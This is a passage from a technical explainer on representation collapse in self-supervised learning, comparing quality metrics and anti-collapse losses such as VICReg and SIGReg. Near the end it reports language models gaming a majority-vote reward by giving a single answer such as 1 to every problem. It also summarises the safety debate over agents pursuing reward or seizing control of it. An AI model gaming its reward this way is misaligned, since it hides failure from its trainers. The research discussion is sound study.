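LiDAR usually did best, but some of its advantage comes from using altered views. With random settings, RankMe on altered views did better. The VICReg comparison also used features, although Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for the projector's output. On VICReg's projector output, LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy.

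Like BYOL, I-JEPA and data2vec have EMA targets and no anti-collapse term, so these results are the most relevant to it. In I-JEPA, effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, peaking at a very different time from accuracy. LiDAR started low and rose steadily, following accuracy more closely.

LiDAR has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. It treats anything the augmentations change as noise, even if a later task needs it. It is also higher when the ratios are more even across directions, so it can fall when an encoder improves. In the example above, reducing the first direction's variance between views from 1 to 0.01 makes that direction far more reliable and raises its ratio to 400, but LiDAR drops from 2 to 1.06.

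### Do these measures predict accuracy across many models?

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 260 vision models and six datasets. It computes several measures, though not LiDAR, on each model's features and compares them with the accuracy of a linear classifier. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and $-1$ when one is the reverse of the other.

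Across all models, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was weak to moderate, between 0.09 and 0.46. Within a single type of architecture, it was usually much stronger, reaching 0.94. Among the 32 purely self-supervised models, however, it was statistically significant on only two of the six datasets. This doesn't contradict Garrido and colleagues, who had warned against comparing models trained with different methods, as these were. For α-ReQ, the correlation among models with $\alpha$ below 1 was negative on three datasets, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

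Two other measures did better on the self-supervised models. Self-Cluster is the average squared cosine similarity between embeddings, rescaled so that an even spread over the sphere gives 0 and a single point gives 1. Its correlation with accuracy was between $-0.63$ and $-0.91$ on five datasets. It would also detect the encoder with two opposite points, because that encoder scores 1.

The other is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position among the embeddings, estimated from the distances between neighbouring ones. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can have a high effective rank, but its intrinsic dimension is 1. Lower intrinsic dimension correlated with higher accuracy on the same five datasets, with coefficients from $-0.46$ to $-0.88$. Collapse also lowers intrinsic dimension, so the measure is unsuitable for detecting collapse.

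### An encoder that got worse while the measures improved

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether a measure would detect a single run going wrong, which comparing finished models does not show. The test used artificial images generated from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict these numbers from the encoder's features. The model's average $R^2$ on new images measured how much of this information could be recovered linearly.

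The encoders were trained with a simplified form of LeJEPA, which adds to the matching loss a term that pushes the projector's output towards a standard normal distribution. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, $R^2$ rose, dropped sharply and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. The declining runs scored better than the others on eight of the eleven label-free measures that Kakati tracked, at every checkpoint after the drop.

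The encoders had lost one combination of the three numbers and kept the rest, while their features became more evenly spread. Part of the rise in RankMe came from the average feature vector, which RankMe does not subtract. If the average contributes a singular value of 8 and two other directions contribute 1 each, the effective rank is 1.89. Halving the average raises it to 2.38 without changing the differences between images. But when Kakati subtracted the average, the rank still rose in 11 of 13 declining runs.

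Kakati also ran three standard methods for detecting sudden changes on every measure. Even the best combinations, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the drop in only 9 of 26 cases, and they raised false alarms too.

The evidence comes from small encoders and one image generator. The decline also disappeared when the shapes in the two views matched only partly instead of being identical. The experiment shows that this kind of silent loss can happen, but not how common it is on photographs or in BYOL and SimSiam.

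### What to log during training

Complete collapse is easy to catch because the spread of the outputs falls towards zero while the matching loss approaches its minimum. For dimensional collapse, it helps to record the full set of singular values of both the projector's output and the features, with and without the mean subtracted.

The individual singular values can give an earlier warning than the effective rank. If the values are 4, 2, 1 and 0.1, a tenfold drop in the last one lowers the effective rank only from 2.76 to 2.63, but is obvious on a logarithmic plot. In the linear model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, directions that cannot escape collapse shrink exponentially, which would appear on such a plot as a falling straight line.

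Each measurement should use the same set of images, and the set should be large enough. A matrix with 512 rows has a rank of at most 512, so one SimSiam batch can't show whether all 2,048 dimensions are in use. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images and found that 10,000 gave more than 95% of the final estimated rank. For I-JEPA, LiDAR needed 1,000 images with 50 views of each.

None of these measurements would have reliably caught the decline in Kakati's runs. Even a small labelled set helps, because a probe trained on it at regular intervals tests what the features encode.

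### Selecting models by a measure, or training on it

Choosing the model with the highest score works best when the candidates are similar and already well tuned. When Thilak and colleagues varied several I-JEPA settings at random, the best model reached 69.0% accuracy. The model with the highest RankMe score reached 53.4%, and the one with the highest LiDAR score reached 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on whether they computed LiDAR from the online or the target network.

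Choosing a checkpoint within a run can be just as unreliable. In Kakati's declining runs, selecting by RankMe or the loss always gave a checkpoint at or after the drop, and selecting by LiDAR did so in all but one. For each criterion, the selected checkpoint's $R^2$ was a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's, no better than taking the last checkpoint.

Training directly on such a measure makes it less informative. Thilak and colleagues point out that random embeddings can satisfy the part of VICReg's loss that rewards variance and penalises correlation, though they are useless for later tasks. In Kakati's runs, the loss kept the effective rank of the projector's output near its maximum before and after the decline, so measuring rank there could not detect what the encoder had lost.

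## Is it better to forbid collapse in the loss itself?

BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse through the way they update the weights. Their losses don't penalise it or indicate whether it has happened. The alternative is to add an anti-collapse term to the loss, which penalises collapsed embeddings directly. A constant encoder is then no longer optimal, and training can work without the stop-gradient, the predictor and the EMA target. These methods come within a point or two of BYOL on photographs, but methods with an EMA target still score slightly higher on ImageNet and are the usual choice for video.

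### VICReg, term by term

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, describe a loss with three terms. For two batches of embeddings $Z$ and $Z'$, one for each view, and with the weights used on ImageNet, it is

$$\ell = 25\,s(Z,Z')+25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+[c(Z)+c(Z')].$$

- The invariance term $s$ is the average squared distance between the embeddings of matching views.
- The variance term penalises every coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. For $d$ coordinates, $v(Z) = \frac1d\sum_j\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+0.0001}\big)$.
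- The covariance term penalises coordinates that carry the same information, $c(Z) = \frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z^i,z^j)^2$.

For a constant encoder, $s$ and $c$ are zero, but each $v$ is $1-0.01 = 0.99$, so the loss is $25\times1.98 = 49.5$. The loss is zero when embeddings match between views and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of at least 1.

The covariance term penalizes dimensional collapse. If every coordinate of the earlier encoder's two opposite points is 1 or $-1$, the variance penalty is zero, but every pair of coordinates has a covariance of 1 or $-1$, so $c = d-1$. VICReg's projector has 8,192 output coordinates, which makes the loss 16,382.

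Bardes and colleagues penalise low standard deviation rather than low variance because the slope of the variance approaches zero as the embeddings converge to a single point. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance has a slope of 0.02 and the square root in the formula has a slope of 0.71, so the push away from collapse is about 35 times stronger with the square root.

In the two-weight model with $a = 1.5$, $c = 1$ and weight decay of 0.05, a stop-gradient run that started on the balanced curve at 0.05 collapsed. VICReg has no predictor, and at $w = 0.05$ its variance term pushes the encoder weight up with a strength of about 60, while matching and weight decay together pull it down with a strength of 2.5. The weight grows to 0.82, where the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 and the variance term switches off. The loss there is still 16.7 because the two views differ, but it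 is far below the loss of 49.5 at collapse.

### Barlow Twins

*Barlow Twins* (2021) penalises redundancy in a similar way but needs no separate variance term. After subtracting each coordinate's batch mean, it computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between coordinate $i$ of one view's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the other's. In the form that *On the Optimal Representation Efficiency of Barlow Twins* (2025) gives, the loss is

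$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first sum is zero when each coordinate agrees perfectly between views, and the second is zero when different coordinates are uncorrelated. A constant encoder's output has no variance, so its correlations are zero divided by zero. If a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, the correlations are all zero and the loss is $d$.

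Barlow Twins computes its loss from correlations, which don't depend on the size of the embeddings, so shrinking them doesn't lower the loss. However, its two branches share a single correlation matrix, whereas VICReg regularises each branch separately, which makes VICReg better suited to branches that process different kinds of data. When Bardes and colleagues trained both methods on pictures and their captions, VICReg ranked the right caption first for 33.6% of pictures and Barlow Twins for 31.4%.

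### Adding the terms to BYOL and SimSiam

Bardes and colleagues also added their variance and covariance terms to other methods. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after 100 epochs, with one run per setting.

| Method | No added term | Variance | Variance and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| SimSiam without batch normalisation | 35.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
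| The same, also without a predictor | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| VICReg's network, no stop-gradient or predictor | Collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |

In the last two rows, the variance term alone prevents complete collapse but leaves accuracy below 58%, and adding the covariance term raises it by about ten points. BYOL and standard SimSiam gain nothing from the covariance term, which fits the evidence that they already decorrelate their embeddings implicitly. Bardes and colleagues suggest that BYOL gains from the variance term because its embeddings would otherwise collapse very slowly, but a difference of 0.9 points between single runs is weak evidence for this.

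The third row shows the most practical result. SimSiam loses half its accuracy without batch normalisation, and adding the variance term recovers nearly all of that loss. With 1,000 epochs of training, VICReg reached 73.2%, the same as Barlow Twins and about a point below BYOL's 74.3%.

### Why LeJEPA aims for a Gaussian

VICReg and Barlow Twins control only variances and correlations. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prescribes the whole distribution of the embeddings. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, in which each coordinate is an independent standard normal variable, so the embeddings vary equally in all directions.

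They justify this target by asking which embeddings would best serve an unknown later task. With the total variance fixed, they prove three results.

1. For a linear probe with a penalty on its weights, uneven embeddings always have some task on which the probe is more biased than it would be with even ones.
2. For a linear probe without a penalty, even embeddings minimise the variance of the probe's weights across training sets.
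3. For two common nonlinear probes, which average the labels of nearby examples, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises the bias measure they analyse. For one of the two, that measure is an upper bound on the bias.

The first result concerns the worst case. Suppose an embedding has variances of 1.9 and 0.1 in two directions, and the probe's penalty is 0.1 on the same scale. The probe then underestimates an effect by 5% in the strong direction and by 50% in the weak one. With a variance of 1 in both directions, it underestimates either effect by 9%. Equal variances therefore reduce the worst-case error, but a task that depends on the strong direction does better with unequal ones.

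The second result matters less than it appears to, because the extra variance in the weights doesn't reduce accuracy. Without a penalty, rescaling a direction changes the probe's weights but not its predictions.

### How SIGReg works

Directly comparing a cloud of points with a Gaussian is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so LeJEPA's anti-collapse term, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), makes many one-dimensional comparisons instead. It does the following for each batch of $N$ embeddings:

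1. Draw random directions $a$ of length one, by default 1,024 of them, with a fresh set at every training step.
2. Project the embeddings onto each direction, which gives $N$ numbers $u_n = a\cdot z_n$.
3. Compute their empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi_a(t) = \frac1N\sum_n e^{itu_n}$. This is the average of a wave of frequency $t$ over the batch, and all frequencies together describe the distribution of the numbers completely.
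4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley test:

$$T(a) = N\int\big|\hat\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,e^{-t^2/2}\,dt .$$

5. Average $T(a)$ over the directions.

The code approximates the integral with 17 values of $t$ between $-5$ and 5. The complete loss is $\lambda$ times SIGReg plus $1-\lambda$ times a matching term. The matching term is the squared distance from each view's embedding to the average embedding of the image's large crops. The recommended $\lambda$ is 0.05.

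Under SIGReg, the constant output with the lowest loss is the zero vector, which scores $T = 0.41N$, or 105 for a batch of 256 images. Embeddings drawn from the target Gaussian score about 1.06 rather than zero at any batch size, because a finite sample never matches the distribution exactly.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the embeddings' projection onto every direction is standard normal, the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian. So if the test had unlimited data and checked every direction, no collapsed encoder could pass it. They also prove that the test's gradient stays bounded however extreme the embeddings are, which helps keep training stable.

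Matching only a few moments, such as means and covariances, gives no such guarantee. If one coordinate is standard normal and a second is the same number with a random sign, both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is zero. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are therefore zero, although the points lie on two crossing lines. SIGReg detects that the points are not jointly Gaussian because their projection onto a diagonal is exactly zero half the time. Balestriero and LeCun show that VICReg corresponds to SIGReg with a test that compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction.

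With a finite number $M$ of directions, the guarantee depends on how smooth the distribution is. If the tested directions match perfectly, the bound on the average error over all directions shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2\alpha/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of coordinates and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. With $K = 64$ and $M = 1{,}024$, this factor is 0.80 if $\alpha = 1$ and 0.001 if $\alpha = 31.5$. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the embeddings of deep networks are smooth enough, and that drawing new directions at each step covers the space over time. In their tests, 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

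### LeJEPA's results

LeJEPA has no stop-gradient, predictor or EMA target, and doesn't need a schedule for weight decay. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 networks from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% under a linear probe. On full ImageNet, they report 79% with ViT-H/14, a vision transformer with about 630 million parameters. Using an averaged copy of the encoder to supply the targets still improved vision transformers slightly, but training did not collapse without it.

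The LeJEPA paper also states that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA when the encoders are transferred to other datasets, but its averages over eight datasets are more mixed. The third column shows an improved I-JEPA with added randomness in its prediction task.

| Labelled images per class | LeJEPA, 304 million parameters | I-JEPA, 632 million | Improved I-JEPA, 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|
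| 1 | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| All | 79.5% | 78.5% | 80.7% |

LeJEPA performs about as well as the original I-JEPA and worse than the improved one, but it has half the parameters and trains for 100 epochs instead of 300.

The method is also more sensitive to its settings than "stable" suggests. No setting caused collapse, but using one large crop in a set of four lowered ImageNet accuracy to 53.1%, compared with 72.3% for two large crops. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, point out that accuracy on a 100-class subset varied by up to 7.7 points with $\lambda$.

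Das and Chaudhari also trained LeJEPA themselves, using the smaller ViT-B/16, and got 72.1% on ImageNet after 100 epochs. This confirms that other researchers can train the method without the usual safeguards, although it does not reproduce a particular published figure.

### What SIGReg fails to detect

Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg often can't detect dimensional collapse in a batch of ordinary size. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to part of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted the points to minimise SIGReg. They then checked whether the test could tell these batches from true Gaussian samples at the usual 5% level. The test accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32. Testing more directions didn't help, but the test did reject the 48-dimensional batches when the batch size was raised to 1,024.

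Sampling noise explains this. If embeddings fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, with the same total variance, then the variance of their projections differs from one direction to another. The size of this difference, measured as a variance over random directions, is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)} .$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.010. But even for a perfect Gaussian, the variance estimated from $N$ samples fluctuates by about $2/N$ on the same scale, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256 and 0.002 for 1,024. The smaller batch is therefore too noisy to reveal the missing dimensions.

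The danger is somewhat smaller in training than in this experiment, because Das and Chaudhari optimised each batch separately, whereas an encoder has to produce acceptable embeddings for every batch. On new batches from a collapsed encoder, the average SIGReg value is still above the Gaussian value, so some pressure to spread out remains. But Das and Chaudhari also measured the effective dimension of LeJEPA's embeddings, and it stayed far below the number of coordinates throughout training.

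Their second objection is that the matching term conflicts with the Gaussian target. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of an embedding is independent of its direction. If all views of image $i$ have embeddings of length $\rho_i$, and $D_i$ measures how much their directions disagree, the matching term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. The sum is 0.8 if the more ambiguous image, with disagreement 0.4, gets the shorter embedding, and 1.7 if it gets the longer one. Matching therefore gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, and the trained encoders showed this pattern.

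To test whether an embedding's length and direction need to be independent, the PolarReg paper replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on length, direction and the dependence between them. This raised accuracy on the 100-class subset of ImageNet from 78.9% to 80.0%. Dropping the dependence penalty raised it further, to 81.0%, so enforcing the Gaussian more strictly did not give the best accuracy. The final version, PolarReg, reached 82.4%.

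PolarReg itself uses a stop-gradient. It calculates a slightly better position for each embedding, treats that position as a constant, and moves the embedding towards it. The stop-gradient is only a convenient way to compute the update, because close to the target position the gradient is the same as that of an ordinary penalty. Collapse is a bad solution with or without the stop-gradient.

### Do asymmetric methods still perform better?

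Ponce and colleagues write that methods based on a stop-gradient or an EMA target often outperform those that decorrelate features. Das and Chaudhari's ImageNet comparison supports this for ViT-B/16. DINO and iBOT both learn from an EMA target, and VISReg is a variant of LeJEPA.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 400 | 79.8% |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2% |
| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7% |
| VISReg | 400 | 75.7% |
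| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1% |

The methods also differ in their augmentations and tuning, so the gap may not be due entirely to how they prevent collapse. An EMA target can improve accuracy even when it isn't needed to prevent collapse, as it does in LeJEPA, where the averaged encoder is optional. In the matched comparison by Tao and colleagues, where every method had an EMA target, VICReg was within 0.3 points of BYOL. Some of the advantage of asymmetric methods may therefore come from averaging the weights.

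On video the difference is larger. According to Ponce and colleagues, as of 2025 VICReg, Barlow Twins and SimCLR had not yet succeeded in learning to classify actions, and the leading model, V-JEPA, used an EMA target. They also describe the stop-gradient and EMA as standard in state-of-the-art models, citing I-JEPA and DINOv2, a large image model from Meta. In *From Alignment to Prediction*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) still count a stop-gradient or EMA target among the defining features of JEPAs and include V-JEPA 2 in this family, though they do not detail how individual models are trained.

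Ponce and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Sansone and colleagues that adds a classification task with randomly assigned labels and has theoretical guarantees against collapse. A constant encoder would fail at this task because it produces the same output for every input, whatever the label. De Melo Costa and colleagues list frozen teachers as another safeguard. These are target networks that never change during training, like the random network that inspired BYOL.

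### SIGReg or a better predictor?

De Melo Costa and colleagues compared an anti-collapse term (SIGReg) with a change to the training dynamics (ResidualPred, their predictor that starts close to the identity). They added one or both to I-JEPA, which has an EMA target and a predictor. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 30 epochs, with five runs per setting.

| Method | Accuracy | Effective rank |
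|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With ResidualPred | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

Both changes raised the effective rank by nearly the same amount, but ResidualPred improved accuracy by 2.5 points more. Spreading the embeddings out therefore accounts for only part of ResidualPred's benefit. Adding SIGReg to ResidualPred raised accuracy by another half a point, which is about the same as the variation between runs.

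These accuracies are low because training was short, and ResidualPred's lead narrows with longer training. The comparison also doesn't test LeJEPA, which has neither a predictor nor an EMA target. The result suggests that an anti-collapse term helps a JEPA early in training, and that a better predictor can help at least as much.

Their linear theory describes both changes in the same terms. Near collapse, a direction grows if the ratio $\mu$ of drive to decay exceeds 1. Adding SIGReg with strength $\rho$ lowers this threshold to $1-\rho/p^2$, where $p$ is the factor by which the predictor multiplies that direction. In the running example, a predictor fixed at $p = 1$ gives $\mu = 0.67$, so the encoder collapses unless $\rho$ is above 0.33. A very weak SIGReg term may therefore not be enough to prevent collapse when a stop-gradient is still in place.

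### What an anti-collapse term guarantees

A constant encoder does not minimise the VICReg or LeJEPA loss if the network can produce better-spread embeddings. This doesn't depend on the initial weights, the optimiser or a predictor that learns fast enough. BYOL and SimSiam have no comparable guarantee.

But the constant encoder is still a stationary point. When all the embeddings in a batch coincide, each equals the batch average, and the gradient of VICReg's variance term is exactly zero. SIGReg's gradient is also zero when every embedding is zero. Near collapse, however, even tiny differences between embeddings grow quickly under VICReg, whereas they shrink in the linear model of SimSiam with weight decay.

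Training also may not reach the optimum, as LeJEPA's uneven embeddings show. The penalties are only estimates from a batch. VICReg normally uses 2,048 images and 8,192 coordinates, and 2,048 points can't vary in 8,192 independent directions. Even perfectly independent coordinates with a variance of 1 would therefore have a loss of about 8, due to chance correlations within the batch. This is well below the 49.5 for a constant encoder, but it means that one batch isn't enough to verify that the coordinates are uncorrelated. SIGReg's estimate has a small bias towards shrinkage. For normally distributed embeddings and a batch of $N$ images, the loss is lowest at a variance of about $1-2/N$ instead of 1, which is 0.98 for a batch of 128.

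Finally, well-spread embeddings may still contain the wrong features, because the views and the matching term largely determine which features the encoder keeps. Balestriero and LeCun found that LeJEPA's final loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with accuracy across runs, so the loss can help choose between finished models. In Kakati's runs with a simplified LeJEPA, however, the loss kept falling after the encoder had lost some of the information it was meant to learn.

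## Should trained behaviour be predicted from the loss's optimum or from the training dynamics?

A constant encoder minimizes BYOL's loss, so we would expect BYOL to learn one if we looked only at the optimum. The linear theory, which follows the weights through training, explains why it usually doesn't. Neither method of prediction is always better, because each depends on assumptions that can fail.

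Predicting from the optimum means finding the weights that minimise the loss and assuming that training ends near them. This assumption holds only if training gets close to a minimum and the update follows the loss, which BYOL's update does not. If there are several minima, the network must also behave the same way at all of them for the prediction to work.

To predict trained behaviour from the dynamics, we work out where the update rule takes the initial weights. This assumes that people will train with the same kind of network, data, optimiser, settings and length of training as in the analysis. The linear theory assumes very small steps and no nonlinear layers, so applying it to a ResNet is an extrapolation.

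### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Sometimes training does minimise its loss, but the loss doesn't determine the result. A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x$. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, multiplying it by ever larger numbers brings the logistic loss, $\sum_n\log(1+e^{-y_nw\cdot x_n})$ with labels $y_n=\pm1$, as close to zero as we like. Every direction that separates the classes is therefore equally good in the limit.

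Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless picks one direction. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_n\hat w\cdot x_n\ge1$ for every example, and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The loss never mentions this distance.

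Their illustration includes positive examples at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ and negative examples at the opposite points. A classifier pointing along $(1,0)$ gets all four right with a margin of 0.5, while one along $(1,1)$ has a margin of 1.41. If the weights are $(10,0)$, each example pulls on them with a strength of about $e^{-y_nw\cdot x_n}$, which is $e^{-5}$ for the first positive example and $e^{-15}$ for the second. The first pull is 22,000 times stronger and raises the second weight three times as fast as the first, so the classifier turns towards the diagonal.

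For almost every dataset, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving it eventually requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/t$, so it is a poor guide to how much remains to be learned. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000. Its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period because larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

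The theorem holds for any initial weights and any sufficiently small step size, so it is much stronger than the results for BYOL. But it depends on the optimiser. In one test with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the model also classified every training example correctly, but after two million epochs its weights still pointed in a different direction from the one the theorem predicts. The theorem also covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active units has stopped changing.

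### Language models that reward their own majority answer

Other procedures do reach a degenerate optimum, sometimes after working well for hundreds of steps. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with a majority vote among the model's own answers.

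1. Sample 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems from the current model.
2. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights to make rewarded solutions more likely.

A model that gives the same answer to every problem receives the full reward, much as a constant encoder minimises BYOL's loss.

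Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, on each of three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's on all three sets, and on two of them it matched training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, then collapsed just as the training reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was producing incoherent text and giving 1 as the answer to every problem.

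Later work found the same failure in other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. On one question about a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model correctly derived 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$ but gave 0 as its final answer to both, with a reward of 1.0. At least in these two cases, the model could still solve the problem, and only the final answer, which the reward measured, had collapsed.

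*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models under majority voting, while a variant that also used rephrased questions remained stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every method that rewards a model's own confidence or agreement eventually collapses, whatever its settings. A finite set of experiments can't establish that for every method, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still treats the question of when such training works as unsettled. It also notes that some reported gains may come from contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems.

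### Why one answer takes over

The reward alone does not predict that training will collapse to a single answer for every problem. A model that always gave the correct answer would also agree with itself every time and receive the full reward. So would a model that gave a different wrong answer to each problem, as long as it repeated that answer on every attempt. We need the training dynamics to explain the collapse.

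If each problem evolved separately, training would produce the early improvement but not the later collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose that individual answers are correct 40% of the time and the most likely answer is correct on 60% of problems. Training would then raise accuracy from 40% to 60% and stop.

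The model's answers to different problems don't change independently, because all problems share the same weights. A simplified calculation shows how one answer can spread. Suppose the model has a preference for answering 1 that training raises or lowers for all problems together, and that 1 has probability $p$ on a given problem. If 1 is the most common answer to that problem, training on it raises the preference at a rate of $p(1-p)$. If another answer is the most common, with probability $q$, training lowers the preference at a rate of $qp$.

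On hard problems the leading answer may have a probability of only 0.2. A problem on which the answer 1 leads then raises the preference for 1 by 0.16, while a problem on which 1 comes second with probability 0.1 lowers it by 0.02. The preference therefore grows if 1 leads on more than one problem in nine. As it grows, 1 takes the lead on more problems, so the preference grows faster.

Easy problems resist this process. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and the answer 1 has a probability of 0.01, the shared preference must raise the odds of 1 relative to the correct answer 90-fold before 1 becomes the more likely answer. On the hard problem, it only has to double them. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse after three training passes over the easiest third of DAPO, although they warn that longer training might still cause it.

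*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the problems' influence on one another causes the collapse. Removing the direction of change that the problems share prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse also grew with the number of training problems and with the uncertainty of the original model's answers. Correcting only the imbalance in how often each answer appears moved the instability to another shared direction, and the model still lost accuracy.

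### What differs from BYOL?

Shafayat and colleagues do not discuss BYOL, but their procedure resembles it in that the model produces its own targets and the update treats them as constants.

In majority-vote training, however, holding the target constant makes almost no difference. Let $p_a$ be the probability of answer $a$ to some problem. With many samples, the majority answer is the most likely one, $a^\star$, and the update follows the gradient of $p_{a^\star}$. Leaving ties aside, the true objective has the same gradient:

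$$\nabla\max_a p_a = \nabla p_{a^\star}.$$

The update therefore performs gradient ascent on a real objective, apart from a weak penalty for departing from the original model. The closest parallel is SimSiam without a predictor, where the stop-gradient only halves the gradient and training collapses. BYOL's success gives no reason to expect majority-vote training to be stable, because majority-vote training has no counterpart to the predictor.

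Freezing the targets also affects the two methods differently. When Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers from the original model as targets, training became much more stable and accuracy was comparable. In BYOL, a frozen random target network also prevents collapse, but accuracy stays low. Fixed targets work for the language model because its initial majority answers are already often right, whereas BYOL starts from random weights, so its targets have to improve during training.

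### Does training produce an agent that pursues reward?

AI safety researchers have had a related argument about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. In his account, an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish develops habits that concern rubbish. If it later learns that pressing a button produces reward, those habits give it no reason to press it. Turner is disputing a common view that training selects agents for high reward, so a capable agent will end up pursuing reward itself, perhaps by taking control of whatever delivers it.

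Turner rejects two arguments for predicting behaviour from the optimum. The first relies on theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the highest reward. These theorems require exploration that no real agent could carry out, since trying every action at least once would soon destroy it. An agent that never presses the button is never reinforced for pressing it. Turner answers the second argument, that training selects for reward, by arguing that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

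Critics reply that the training algorithm still searches for policies with high reward, even if the resulting policy has no concept of reward. Some also point to language models that exploit flaws in their rewards. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

Majority-vote training is such a method, so its collapse is relevant to the dispute. The collapsed model gets full reward without solving anything, but this doesn't show that it pursues reward. If the trainers began rewarding correct answers instead, it would presumably keep answering 1 until further updates changed it. The collapse therefore doesn't refute Turner's claim about goals, but it does show a limit to his point about exploration. An agent may never find a hidden button, but a mathematics model often samples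 1 as an answer, and training can reinforce that answer without any deliberate search for reward.

Turner says a similar lesson applies to losses, but does not discuss self-supervised learning. The parallel with BYOL is loose because BYOL involves no exploration.

### Path dependence and safety cases

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the final model generalises, and early interventions can have large effects. In that case, predicting the result requires knowing the order in which the model learns its features.

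Path dependence is a separate question from whether dynamics matter. The maximum-margin result comes from the dynamics but does not depend on the initial weights. Agreement between repeated runs does not show that path dependence is low, because repeating a run with new random weights tests its sensitivity to chance, not to changes in the procedure. Repeated runs of SimSiam gave almost identical accuracy, but removing the stop-gradient made it collapse.

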